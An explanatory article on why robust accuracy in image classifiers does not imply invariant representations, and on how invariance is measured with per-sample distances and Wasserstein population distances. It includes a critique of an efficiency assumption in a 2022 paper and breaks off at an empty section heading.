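# Robust Accuracy and Representational Invariance: Why One Does Not Guarantee the Other, and How Invariance Is Measured

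## Transformations, representations and two questions about a model

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the parameters of these operations until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. Its builders usually want the label to stay the same when the picture changes in ways that don't affect what it shows. For example, a handwritten 4 should still be labeled 4 when the page is tilted.

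That wish covers two different properties. A model has high robust accuracy if it labels most pictures correctly under every change in some chosen set. It is invariant if it computes the same internal description of a picture under every change in that set. High robust accuracy does not guarantee invariance, because a network can label every slanted 4 correctly while computing a different internal description for each slant.

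### One digit, five rotations

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digit images, each 28 pixels by 28. A network receives an image of a 4 from MNIST as a list x of 784 brightness values. Rotating the image clockwise by 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees gives four more inputs that show the same 4. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) used these rotations to test LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*.

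Each of the five copies passes through the same stages. Every layer of the network takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them and hands on a new list. The list at whichever layer one chooses to look at is the representation of the input (the literature also says "embedding", "features" or "activations"). The last layer puts out ten numbers, one per digit, called logits. They are raw scores and can take any value. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities by the rule

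p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the label is the digit with the highest probability.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, splits this chain in two by writing a classifier as f = c∘h, where h computes the representation from the input and the head c turns the representation into a prediction. The split can be made at any layer. If h ends at the logits, the head only applies softmax and chooses the largest value.

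Here is the 4 going through an imaginary network that classifies images only as 4, 7 or 9. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Rotation | Logits for 4, 7, 9 | Probability of 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6, 1, 2 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 15° | 5.5, 1, 2 | 0.96 | 4 |
| 30° | 5, 1, 2 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 45° | 4, 1, 2 | 0.84 | 4 |
| 60° | 3, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 4 |

All five labels are right. The score for 4 meanwhile falls by half, and nobody who looked only at the last column would know.

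Whether a network is invariant also depends on the layer, so any statement about invariance needs to specify one. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits 6, 1, 2 and the logits 9, 4, 5 give the same probabilities. A network that produced the first triple for the upright digit and the second for the tilted one would be invariant at the softmax output but not at the logits.

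### Which changes count

The transformation set, written A, is the collection of changes under test. In the example, A = {a₀, a₁₅, a₃₀, a₄₅, a₆₀}, where a₃₀(x) is the image x turned by 30 degrees and a₀ leaves the image unchanged. Wang and colleagues also built a set that removes progressively more fine texture, and another that rescales the brightness values and includes the photographic negative. Robustness and invariance are always relative to A. A network that handles 60 degrees perfectly may fail at 90, and testing only the rotations in the example would not reveal the failure.

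The changes are assumed to leave the correct label as it was. Wang and colleagues state this as half of their first assumption: for every a in A, a(x) has the same label as x. They consider this necessary for training on transformed data to be of any use. The other half, that transforming independent samples leaves them independent, matters for their error bounds.

Transformations can easily change a digit's label. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. For this reason, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) removed rotation from the changes it applied to photographs of house numbers. It also removed sideways shifts, since an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame looks something like a 3. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) aimed to avoid cases like an upside-down 2, which resembles a malformed 5. It also kept each shift within the blank margin around the digit so that none of the digit was cut off.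 Sixty degrees seems a reasonable limit for rotation. When Wang and colleagues tested photographs at every angle, they reported the range within 60 degrees of upright separately, as the range where the label very probably stays the same.

If A contains the half-turn, robust accuracy requires the answer "6" for an inverted 6. If the same image also occurs in the data as an ordinary 9, it requires the answer "9" too, and no classifier can give both. Invariance has a related problem, which Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025) describe in general form in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* and call collisions. Suppose that transforming one input x₁ produces another input x₂ that is already in the data. Exact invariance then requires x₁ and x₂ to have the same representation, so no head can tell the 6 from the 9. They propose requiring invariance only for transformed copies that collide with nothing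 else, but add that near-collisions are the main obstacle in practice.

The effect on real handwritten digits is smaller than this argument suggests. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) compared a network's answers on upright and inverted MNIST digits and found that consistency dropped by only 2–3% for 6 and 9, less than expected. The paper suggests that the network may rely on features that people find hard to detect. Another possible reason is that handwritten 6s don't look exactly like inverted 9s. Still, if the transformations in A change labels, a low score can reflect a fault in the test rather than the model, so it is worth checking A first.

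### Augmentation, invariance and equivariance

The usual way to make a network handle rotated digits is data augmentation, which adds rotated copies to the training data with their original labels, so a tilted 4 is still labeled "4". *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out that this changes the data distribution rather than the model, so it encourages symmetry only indirectly.

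Augmented training encourages invariance only indirectly. For each image x, it minimises an average over a in A of the loss between the prediction on a(x) and the label y. Every term in that average compares a prediction with the answer "4", and none compares the upright 4 with the tilted 4. The objective therefore does not penalise a network for reaching the right answer by separate routes for upright and slanted digits. This is why *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a function learned by augmentation "will not be invariant in general". Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, add that in ordinary training the variants of one image appear in different passes through the data, and nothing marks them as belonging together.

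Alignment regularisation adds a term to the training objective that penalises the distance between the representations of an input and its transformed copy.

Invariance itself is a short equation. A representation h is invariant to A if h(a(x)) = h(x) for every a in A. There is a looser kind of regularity, equivariance, which Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, sets beside it:

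h(a(x)) = ρ(a) h(x).

Here ρ(a) is a change to the representation that depends on the transformation but not on the input. In Dehghani's example, a map of the retina, moving the stimulus moves the pattern of activity by a corresponding amount. For the 4, one coordinate of the representation might record the slant. Turning the image by 15 degrees would then raise that coordinate by 15 and leave the others unchanged, whichever digit the image shows. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(a) changes nothing. A representation is neither equivariant nor invariant if the same rotation changes it one way for one 4 and a different way for another.

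The distinction matters because an invariant representation discards the angle, while an equivariant one keeps it. Dehghani warns that invariance can go too far and discard information the task needs. *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019) illustrates this with 6s and 9s. Rotation can make linearly separable classes no longer separable by a straight line, so forcing invariance makes the task harder. When each rotation gets its own label, a linear classifier sorts the rotated 6s and 9s with 1.1% error. Real networks seem to have some of both properties, in proportions that vary with depth. *SEIS* (2026), which scores the two layer by layer, reports that equivariance falls and invariance rises towards the deeper layers of an image encoder, so a low invariance score at an early layer is not in itself a defect.

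### Two questions

We can ask two questions about a network using the five 4s. Does it predict the right label under every transformation in A, and does its representation stay the same under all of them?

Anyone who can run the model can answer the question about labels, because it concerns only outputs. An image counts as an error if the model mislabels it under any of the five rotations. Answering the question about representations requires access to the model's internals and a choice of layer, and the answer is nearly always a matter of degree. Sevetlidis makes the general distinction that how well a model predicts is a property of the whole map from input to output, whereas invariance is a property of one way of splitting that map into a representation and a head. The imaginary network in the table labels the image correctly under all five rotations, but its logits differ under all five.

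Invariance matters even when a model's labels are right, partly because people reuse representations. They often take a large pretrained network, discard its head and train a new one for a different task. Invariance then gives a guarantee that robust accuracy cannot. If h(a(x)) = h(x), then c′(h(a(x))) = c′(h(x)) for any new head c′, so the new head's output is also stable under the transformation, though it can still be consistently wrong. Knowing only that the old head gave the right labels doesn't tell us how a new head will respond to the parts of the representation that still vary with angle. Eikenberry and colleagues encountered this problem with features from DINO, a network pretrained without labels. A linear classifier on the raw features was 71% accurate on arbitrarily rotated photographs, compared with 94% once a small added network had made the features approximately invariant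 to rotation.

Invariance can also hurt when features are reused, because a new task may depend on information the old one discarded. For example, a program that checks whether a scanned page is the right way up can't use features that stay the same when the page is rotated. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) uses pairs of tasks whose required invariances are known in advance to examine whether the wrong invariances harm transfer, and how much invariance matters compared with dataset size or architecture.

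Inputs also change over time. A network may label every tilted 4 in a test set correctly, but only by a small margin. In the imaginary network, for example, the score for 4 leads the score for 9 by a single point at 60 degrees, and slightly different handwriting could erase that lead. If the representation doesn't change under rotation, the head has less variation to handle.

That argument holds only if the invariance itself persists as the data drift, and the findings on this conflict. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) reports that invariance learned through augmentation decays rapidly as the data move from digits towards pictures of clothing. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) finds that it carries over mildly to unfamiliar data, and *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) calls it fairly robust, based on two-layer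 networks trained on MNIST. The networks and the shifts differ too much across these papers to settle the question. It is safer to assume that an invariance score, like an accuracy figure, describes only the data it was measured on, and to measure again when the data change.

Claims that a model ignores orientation, or that its features are free of nuisance information (information irrelevant to the task), are about the inside of the network. Sevetlidis argues that correct predictions cannot settle such claims, since a representation can carry information that the head never uses. The evidence has to come from a measurement of the representation, or from a restriction on the architecture or training that rules out the alternatives.

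### Where the claim comes from

Dehghani traces the underlying problem to Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch, who asked in 1947 how a nervous system could recognise a chord in another key or a shape that has moved and changed size. They proposed two kinds of mechanism. One combines responses over many transformed versions of the input, and the other uses feedback to bring the input into a standard form. Work on training artificial networks to have chosen invariances goes back at least to Patrice Simard and colleagues in the early 1990s.

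Hernández-García and colleagues observed in 2019 that a network can classify well without having invariant features. They started from the neuroscience finding that, in the primate visual system, responses to an object become less sensitive to changes in its position, size or lighting at later stages of processing. Theoretical work from 2018 had also suggested that artificial networks should learn to ignore nuisance factors as a by-product of training. They tested a convolutional network trained with heavy augmentation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that its features were no more invariant than the raw pixels.

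The 91.5% accuracy they reported alongside this was ordinary test accuracy. They did not report how often the network classified an input correctly under all of the transformations. So the 2019 paper shows that a network can classify well and still have poor invariance, which is a weaker claim than the one later writers cite it for.

The stronger statement developed over two versions of one project. The preprint *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports worst-case accuracy alongside a new invariance score. They argued that augmentation without a penalty on distances is "limited in learning the concept of invariance, despite equally high accuracy". In their view, this matters whenever someone wants more from a model than accuracy in one setting. The preprint cites an earlier paper by Hernández-García and König on augmentation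 but not their 2019 paper, so the two groups may well have reached the point independently.

In the version published at the KDD conference in 2022, Wang and colleagues renamed the preprint's "consistency loss" to "alignment regularization" and now cited the 2019 paper for the claim that high robustness does not necessarily mean a model is truly invariant. They added, from their own experiments, that a high invariance score does not necessarily come with high robust accuracy either.

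## Worst-case robust error

A model's robust error is the share of inputs that it mislabels under at least one transformation in A. Wang and colleagues define it as an expectation, which in slightly simplified notation reads

R_A = E_(x,y) [ max_{a∈A} 1[ŷ(a(x)) ≠ y] ].

The expression inside 1[…] compares ŷ(a(x)), the label the model predicts for the transformed image, with y, the correct label of the original. As long as A preserves labels, y is also correct for the transformed image. The indicator equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree, so the maximum over A is 1 if at least one transformation leads to a wrong label. E averages this maximum over the distribution that generates the image-label pairs. Robust accuracy is 1 − R_A.

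A tester estimates the expectation by averaging over held-out images, which the model did not see in training. With n images and t transformations, this takes at most n × t predictions, since the tester can move on from an image after its first error. Adding rotations to A makes the test stricter but no more precise, because each image still contributes a single 0 or 1. On 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, regardless of the size of A.

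### Ten images, fifty predictions

Suppose a model classifies ten images, each under five rotations, and gets 5 of the 50 predictions wrong. Its average accuracy under transformation is 90%, but its robust accuracy depends on which predictions are wrong. So does its clean accuracy, which counts only the unrotated images.

| Where the five errors fall | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the worst single rotation | Robust accuracy |
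|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, at all five rotations | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Five images, all at 60° | 100% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Five images, each at a different rotation | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The bottom row shows why the maximum must be taken inside the expectation. Measuring accuracy separately at each angle would give 90% all five times and would not reveal that half of the images are misclassified at one or more angles.

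If the average error is e and A has t members, the robust error lies between e and t × e (or 100%, if that is smaller). Here that means between 10% and 50%. If A includes the unchanged image, robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

### Consistent labels and correct labels

Label consistency ignores whether the label is correct. An image counts as consistent if the model gives it the same label under every transformation in A. A model that classifies every 4 as a 9 at every angle is perfectly consistent on 4s but has a robust accuracy of zero on them.

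Robust accuracy guarantees consistent labels only for the images the model classifies correctly at every angle. If robust accuracy is 95%, the model labels those 95% of images consistently. It mislabels each of the other 5% at one or more angles, and may either change its answer between angles or make the same mistake at all of them. Consistency could therefore be anywhere from 95% to 100%.

Real networks can give a photograph the same wrong label at every shift. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested several versions of XCiT, a transformer image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They shifted each photograph by up to six pixels in each direction, wrapping the part pushed off one edge around to the opposite edge. One version chooses its sampling points so that these whole-pixel shifts are harmless. Its labels were 100% consistent,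 and its accuracy was 81.3% both on the original photographs and under the worst of the 169 shifts, so the other 18.7% of photographs got the same wrong label at every shift. The unmodified network was slightly more accurate on the original photographs, at 82.0%, and kept its label after 91.4% of random shifts, but its robust accuracy was only 70.9%.

That 91.4% is an average over random shifts, which is what "consistency" usually means in this literature. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) reports both an average and a worst-case version. The average version is the probability that one random shift leaves the label unchanged. The paper calls the worst-case version "adversarial robustness", but it compares the model's label for the shifted image only with its label for the original, so it is label consistency in the sense used here. The two versions can differ considerably. For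 DINOv2, a successor to DINO, the average was 95.9% and the worst case was 84.2% at a shift size of nine pixels.

Comparing labels takes an extra step when the transformation also changes the correct answer. *TsuGO* (2026) tests language models on problems from the board game Go, where rotating or reflecting the board also changes the position of the winning move. The paper maps each answer back to the original board before comparing it with the model's original answer. Agreement was 60.0% after a half-turn and 64.4% after a horizontal reflection, on only ten problems per model. The paper reports accuracy separately because a model can repeat a wrong move on every version of the board.

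### Finding the worst case

With five fixed rotations, the tester can try all of them and compute the maximum exactly. If A contains every rotation up to 30 degrees, there are infinitely many to try, so the tester has to search. If the search misses every angle that causes an error, the tester counts the image as correct. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true value, apart from sampling error.

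Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much the search matters. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. They compared three searches:

- The gradient search starts from a random rotation and shift, then takes 200 small steps in whichever direction increases the model's loss.
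- The worst-of-10 search draws ten random combinations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
- The grid search tries all combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 775.

These are the accuracies of networks with standard training:

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
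| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The measured robust accuracy of the same MNIST network could thus be 80% or 26%, depending on the search method. The failure of gradient search was surprising because it was usually reliable for attacks that make tiny changes to individual pixels. On CIFAR-10 it did no better than a single random transformation. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks where gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST they also found large flat regions where it has no direction to follow.

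They also found that the angles at which a network fails don't form one continuous range. A network can be right at 10 and 20 degrees and wrong at 15, so checking only the two ends of a range, or a coarse grid of angles, can miss failures.

The table also shows that errors cluster on particular images, as in the top row of the ten-image example. If errors on random transformations of an MNIST digit were independent, with the 94.2% success rate in the second row, about 55% of digits would be classified correctly under all ten transformations. The actual figure was 73%. On ImageNet, independence would give 1%, and the actual figure was 48%. Errors still cluster far too little for average accuracy to substitute for robust accuracy.

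Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the network fails for lack of information when rotating and shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the bordered images. Grid accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### What the choice of A does to the score

Adding transformations to A can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. On the MNIST grid, the standard network scored 89.8% with shifts alone, 71.0% with rotations alone and 26.0% with both. Robustness to one kind of change is also weak evidence of robustness to another. A network the same team trained to withstand tiny pixel changes scored 1.2% on that grid.

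Training on random rotations and shifts raised grid accuracy from 26% to 96% on MNIST. On ImageNet, it raised grid accuracy only from 31% to 33% and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Training on the worst transformation that could be found helped more on ImageNet. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) combined worst-case training with a regulariser in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*.

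The spacing of the grid matters as well as its range. The accuracy of the XCiT version that was perfectly consistent under whole-pixel shifts fell from 81.3% to 78.2% when Michaeli and Soudry allowed half-pixel shifts. They expect finer fractions to lower it further. Two half-pixel shifts often differ by a whole number of pixels, and this network gives the same prediction for both, so their 169 half-pixel shifts amount to only four different tests of it.

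### Recent models

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that, under some test procedures, a one-pixel change altered a network's top label nearly 30% of the time. Much of the recent work tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. This work mostly counts changed answers, so it measures consistency more often than robust accuracy.

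Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, applied 27 small changes to each picture. Shifting the pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers, but 19% of the pictures had at least one changed answer. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. Rotating the pictures by 30 degrees in either direction changed at least one answer for 15% of them with GPT-4o and 16% with Gemini.

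For one smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their figures allow an estimate of robust accuracy. The model kept the same answer under all the visual changes for 71% of samples, and 88% of those stable answers were right. Multiplying the two gives a robust accuracy of about 62%, against a clean accuracy of 79%. Another 9% of samples were stable and wrong. (Elsewhere in the paper the stable share is 64%, which would bring robust accuracy down to about 56%.)

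Average accuracy can stay nearly constant while individual answers change. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted pictures slightly and found that the small model Qwen3-VL-2B went from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times in 27,944 trials. By these counts, its accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%, but 17% of the pictures had at least one changed answer. *GeoBench* (2025), a benchmark of geometry problems, rotated its diagrams randomly by up to 20 degrees, found that the scores of Qwen models barely changed, and concluded that such changes do not significantly affect the results. That conclusion is fair for average scores, but not necessarily for individual answers.

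Larger models were not more stable. Between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 47% to 53%, but the share of pictures with at least one changed answer rose from 47% to 67%. Those shares depend on a debatable choice of A, because Wani and colleagues included pictures with misleading text printed on them, such as a statement that the answer is a particular letter, which they regard as a way of injecting instructions through the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues also included printed instructions, which changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 92% of pictures. Robust accuracy computed over a set with such overlays would mostly measure whether a model follows printed text, so it would be better to report the geometric changes separately.

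GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models, so these figures may not describe the newest ones. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a related test of whether models can recognise rotated written characters. The closed models did better than the open ones, but all of them often failed. The test doesn't measure robust error, but its results make it unlikely that the problem had disappeared by then.

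### Before the label

The final label is the only model output that affects robust error, so the imaginary network's falling confidence in the tilted 4 doesn't raise the error. Wani and colleagues therefore also track the margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen answer and the runner-up. The margin can shrink a lot before any answer changes.

A model's representation of an image can change even when its label doesn't. Shifman and Weiss found that DINOv2's label stayed the same for 93% of images under the worst one-pixel shift. They then used its representation of each image to find the most similar of 1,300 other pictures from the same class. Under the same shifts, the most similar picture stayed the same for only 62% of images. This test is demanding, because a slight change in the representation can swap two pictures that are almost equally similar to the image, but a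 swap still shows that the representation changed.

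## Invariance as the largest distance between representations

A change in an image's nearest neighbour shows that its representation has moved, but not how far. To measure how far, we can take the largest distance, over A, between the representations of two transformed copies of the image. We can extend this measure from one image to a dataset in two ways, which can give completely different results for the same network.

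### One image

For an input x, the per-sample distance is

Δ(x) = sup_(a₁,a₂∈A) d(h(a₁(x)), h(a₂(x))).

Here h(a₁(x)) and h(a₂(x)) are the representations of two transformed copies of x, and d is a distance between vectors. The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that none of these distances exceeds. If A is finite, the supremum is the largest of these distances. The examples below use the ℓ₁ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

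Suppose an imaginary network turns the five rotated copies of a 4 into the following vectors of two numbers.

| Rotation | Representation | Distance to 0° | to 15° | to 30° | to 45° | to 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 15° | (4, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 30° | (3, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 45° | (0, 2) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 60° | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

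Five copies make ten pairs. The largest distance is 5, between the copies at 15° and 45°, so Δ(x) = 5. Δ(x) is zero only when all five vectors are the same, which is exact invariance for this image.

A tester could save work by comparing each copy only with the unrotated image. In this example the shortcut gives 3. The distance between two copies is at most the sum of their distances from the original, so the largest distance between any two copies is at most twice the shortcut's result.

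Averaging the distances over pairs, instead of taking the largest, gives 2.6 here. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* uses an average over randomly drawn pairs of copies, divided by the typical distance between two random samples. An average is easier to estimate by sampling, but it can hide a single pair whose representations are far apart.

### Many images

To score a network on a whole test set, we can average Δ(x) over the images or take its largest value. The average is similar to robust error, which also takes the worst case for each image and then averages. The maximum is stricter, but a single unusual image can determine it. It also can't fall as we add images, so maxima from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

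*Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) measures departures from equivariance by the maximum over both inputs and transformations. It also proves a result that, for invariance, means any exactly invariant function differs from the network, on at least one input, by at least half the largest per-sample distance. For example, an exactly invariant function must give the 15° and 45° copies the same vector v. The network's vectors for those copies are 5 apart, so v must be at least 2.5 away from one of them.

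Berndt and Stühmer (2026), in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, compute the root-mean-square deviation over all inputs for each transformation, then take the largest of these values. This has the same weakness as measuring accuracy at the worst single rotation, because different images can have their largest deviations at different rotations.

In exchange, they can show that their measure lies between one and two times the distance from the model to the nearest exactly equivariant one. The proof requires A to be a group, so applying any two of its members in turn must give another member. The five rotations don't form a group, because 45° followed by 30° makes 75°, which isn't one of them.

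### The population distance

Wang and colleagues introduce their measure of invariance by describing distances between "each pair of the two transformed samples when a sample is transformed". That describes the per-sample distance. The formula that follows is different:

I = sup_(a₁,a₂∈A) D(Q_(a₁), Q_(a₂)).

Q_a is the distribution of the network's outputs when a transforms every image in the dataset, and D is a distance between two distributions. The population distance is the largest D between any two of these output distributions. To compute it for five rotations, a tester runs the whole test set through the network once per rotation and finds the distance between the two sets of outputs that are furthest apart. These sets don't record which output came from which image, so the formula can't compare two transformed copies of the same image. The 2020 preprint has the same mismatch. In it,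 Wang and colleagues describe a successful model as one that maps the variants of the raw data to the same embedding, but they define the distance over distributions.

In this part of the paper, "representation" means the network's output, because the function f in the formula returns softmax probabilities and not the activations of a hidden layer. A score of zero would therefore not show whether the hidden features, which someone might want to reuse with a new head, are invariant. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) instead measures internal activations, individually or by layer, to show where in a network the invariance is. A tester can compute both the per-sample and the population distance at any layer.

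### The Wasserstein metric

Wang and colleagues suggest the Wasserstein metric for D, and they refer readers to *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2013) for examples of its advantages. The metric is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. One advantage is that it depends on how far apart the points are, so if every point in a cloud moves slightly, the distance is small even when the old and new clouds share no points.

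*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) illustrates the idea with warehouses that hold raw material and factories that need it. A haulier charges a set price per unit for each route, and the operator looks for the cheapest plan that empties the warehouses and supplies the factories. Here, the warehouses are the outputs for the dataset under one rotation, the factories are the outputs under another, and the distance between two outputs replaces the price of the route between them.

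Every image gives exactly one output under each rotation, so there are n warehouses and n factories, each with a share of 1/n. As *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) notes, one of the cheapest plans is then a one-to-one matching, so no warehouse has to split its stock. This gives

W₁(Q_(a₁), Q_(a₂)) = min_σ (1/n) Σ_i d(h(a₁(x_i)), h(a₂(x_σ(i)))),

where σ runs over all the ways of matching the n points of one cloud with the n points of the other.

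For example, suppose three images have the outputs 0, 4 and 10 when upright, and 5, 1 and 9 respectively when rotated. The matching with the smallest average distance pairs 0 with 1, 4 with 5 and 10 with 9, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. But the outputs of the individual images moved by 5, 3 and 1, or 3 on average.

### Two images that trade places

The population distance can be 0, which looks like perfect invariance, even when rotation changes every image's representation. Suppose two images have the representations 0 and 1, and rotation swaps them to 1 and 0. Each representation moves by 1, but the population distance is 0 because the set of representations is the same before and after rotation.

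Something similar can happen with real data. Microscope slides usually have no right way up, so a large collection of them looks statistically the same after any rotation. A network's outputs then also have the same distribution after any rotation, whatever the network computes. Even a network built to report the angle of the longest cell on each slide would have a population distance of zero, apart from sampling noise.

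The population distance instead shows whether one can tell from the outputs for a whole dataset which transformation was applied. This is enough for someone who only needs totals, such as the number of 4s in a batch of scanned forms, but not for someone who needs each form's representation to stay the same under the transformation.

The error only goes one way, because the population distance never exceeds the average per-sample distance:

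W₁(Q_(a₁), Q_(a₂)) ≤ (1/n) Σ_i d(h(a₁(x_i)), h(a₂(x_i))) ≤ (1/n) Σ_i Δ(x_i).

The first inequality holds because the minimum is taken over all matchings, including the one that matches every image with itself, so it can't be larger than the value for that matching. The second holds because Δ(x_i) is the largest distance for image i over all pairs of transformations. The right-hand side doesn't depend on a₁ or a₂, so the bound also holds for the pair of transformations with the largest population distance. A large population distance therefore proves that the representation depends on the transformation, but a small one is little evidence of invariance.

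The second inequality can leave a gap even if no images trade places. Suppose one image has the outputs 0, 2 and 1 at three rotations, and another has 10, 11 and 12. Each image has a per-sample distance of 2, so the average is 2. But the first image moves most between the first two rotations, and the second moves most between the first and the third. The largest average movement for any single pair of rotations is 1.5, so the population distance is 1.5.

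### The efficiency assumption

Wang and colleagues prove a result, Proposition A.2, that closes the gap in the first inequality under an extra assumption. It compares the original images with one transformed version of them:

W₁(Q_(a₀), Q_a) = Σ_i ‖f(x_i) − f(a(x_i))‖₁.

The right-hand side adds up how far each image's output moved in ℓ₁ distance. It lacks the usual factor of 1/n, so on 1,000 images the sum is 1,000 times the standard Wasserstein distance. The proof omits the factor on both sides, so the equality isn't affected, but the generalisation bound based on it is looser than it needs to be.

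The extra assumption is what they call efficiency. The output for a transformed image must lie at least as close to the output for its own original as to the output for any other original:

‖f(a(x)) − f(x)‖₁ ≤ ‖f(a(x)) − f(x′)‖₁ for every other image x′.

They interpret this as requiring transformations to make only minor changes to an image.

The proof starts with the Wasserstein distance written as a minimum over matchings, as above. It then relies on efficiency for the claim that each original lies at least as close to its own copy as to any other image's copy. If so, pairing every original with its own copy minimizes the total distance.

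The claim in the middle doesn't follow from the assumption. Efficiency is about the distances from one copy to the originals, whereas the claim is about the distances from one original to the copies. For example, if two originals are at 0 and 10 and their copies are at −8 and 6, each copy is closer to its own original (8 against 18, and 4 against 6), so efficiency holds. But the original at 0 is 8 away from its own copy and only 6 away from the other one.

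The proposition is still true. Any matching pairs each copy with exactly one original, so the total distance is a sum over the copies. By efficiency, each copy is closest to its own original, so matching them that way gives the smallest total. In the example, matching each image with itself gives a total of 12, and the alternative gives 24.

The assumption that each copy stays closest to its own original is a condition on the trained model as well as on the transformation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint. The swap example violates it, because each copy lands on the other image's original. By the proposition, every network whose population distance from the originals understates how far its images moved also violates it. We would therefore have to check the assumption before we could know that the population distance is accurate, and by then we would already have learned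 a substantial part of what we wanted to know about invariance.

But it doesn't require the distances to be small. Originals at 0 and 100 with copies at 40 and 60 satisfy it, even though each copy is 40 away from its original.

Efficiency isn't necessary for the equality either. Suppose a rotation shifts every output by the same vector, as when the slant coordinate rises by 15 for every digit. The average output then shifts by that vector too, and no matching can produce that shift with less average movement, so the Wasserstein distance equals the distance each image moved. This holds even if many copies land nearer to other originals. The population distance is therefore accurate when a representation shifts uniformly, but it can mislead when images move differently.

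### How often the assumption holds

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues tested efficiency on 1,000 MNIST training images and their copies rotated by 60°. They counted how often an original lay closest to its own copy, which is the version of efficiency the proof uses. They also compared the distance between originals and their own copies with an estimate of the Wasserstein distance.

| Training | Originals closest to their own copy | Distance to own copies | Wasserstein estimate |
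|---|---|---|---|
| No rotated images | 0.5% | 217,968 | 152,736 |
| Data augmentation | 15.2% | 42,237 | 38,118 |
| Worst-case augmentation with an alignment penalty | 99.9% | 1,084 | 1,084 |

These distances can't come from softmax outputs. Two probability vectors are at most 2 apart in ℓ₁ distance, so the distances for 1,000 pairs could add up to at most 2,000. The numbers probably come from the logits.

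The estimate uses a greedy method, which matches each original in turn with the nearest copy still available. This matching is valid but may not be the best one, so the true Wasserstein distance could be lower. For the network trained without rotated images, the population distance therefore understates the movement by at least 30%. Efficient algorithms can easily compute the exact value for 1,000 images, although Wang and colleagues considered it too hard to compute because it involves permutations. These algorithms find the best matching without trying every possible one, of which there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ for just 70 points, according to *Computational Optimal Transport*.

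In a harder test, half of the images were 15° rotations of the other half. The share of originals closest to their own rotated copy fell to 0.1% for the first network, 2.1% for the second and 71.1% for the third. The distance between originals and their own copies exceeded the estimate by 78% for the first network and 35% for the second, but by only 2% for the third, even though 29% of its originals were not closest to their own copy.

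Wang and colleagues conclude that efficiency holds for the network trained with the penalty, where they use it, but not in general. That conclusion is a reasonable justification for replacing the Wasserstein distance with the simpler ℓ₁ distance during training, as they intend. It is a poor basis for comparing networks by the population distance, because in both tests that distance understated the movement most for the network whose images moved furthest.

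### The vertices assumption

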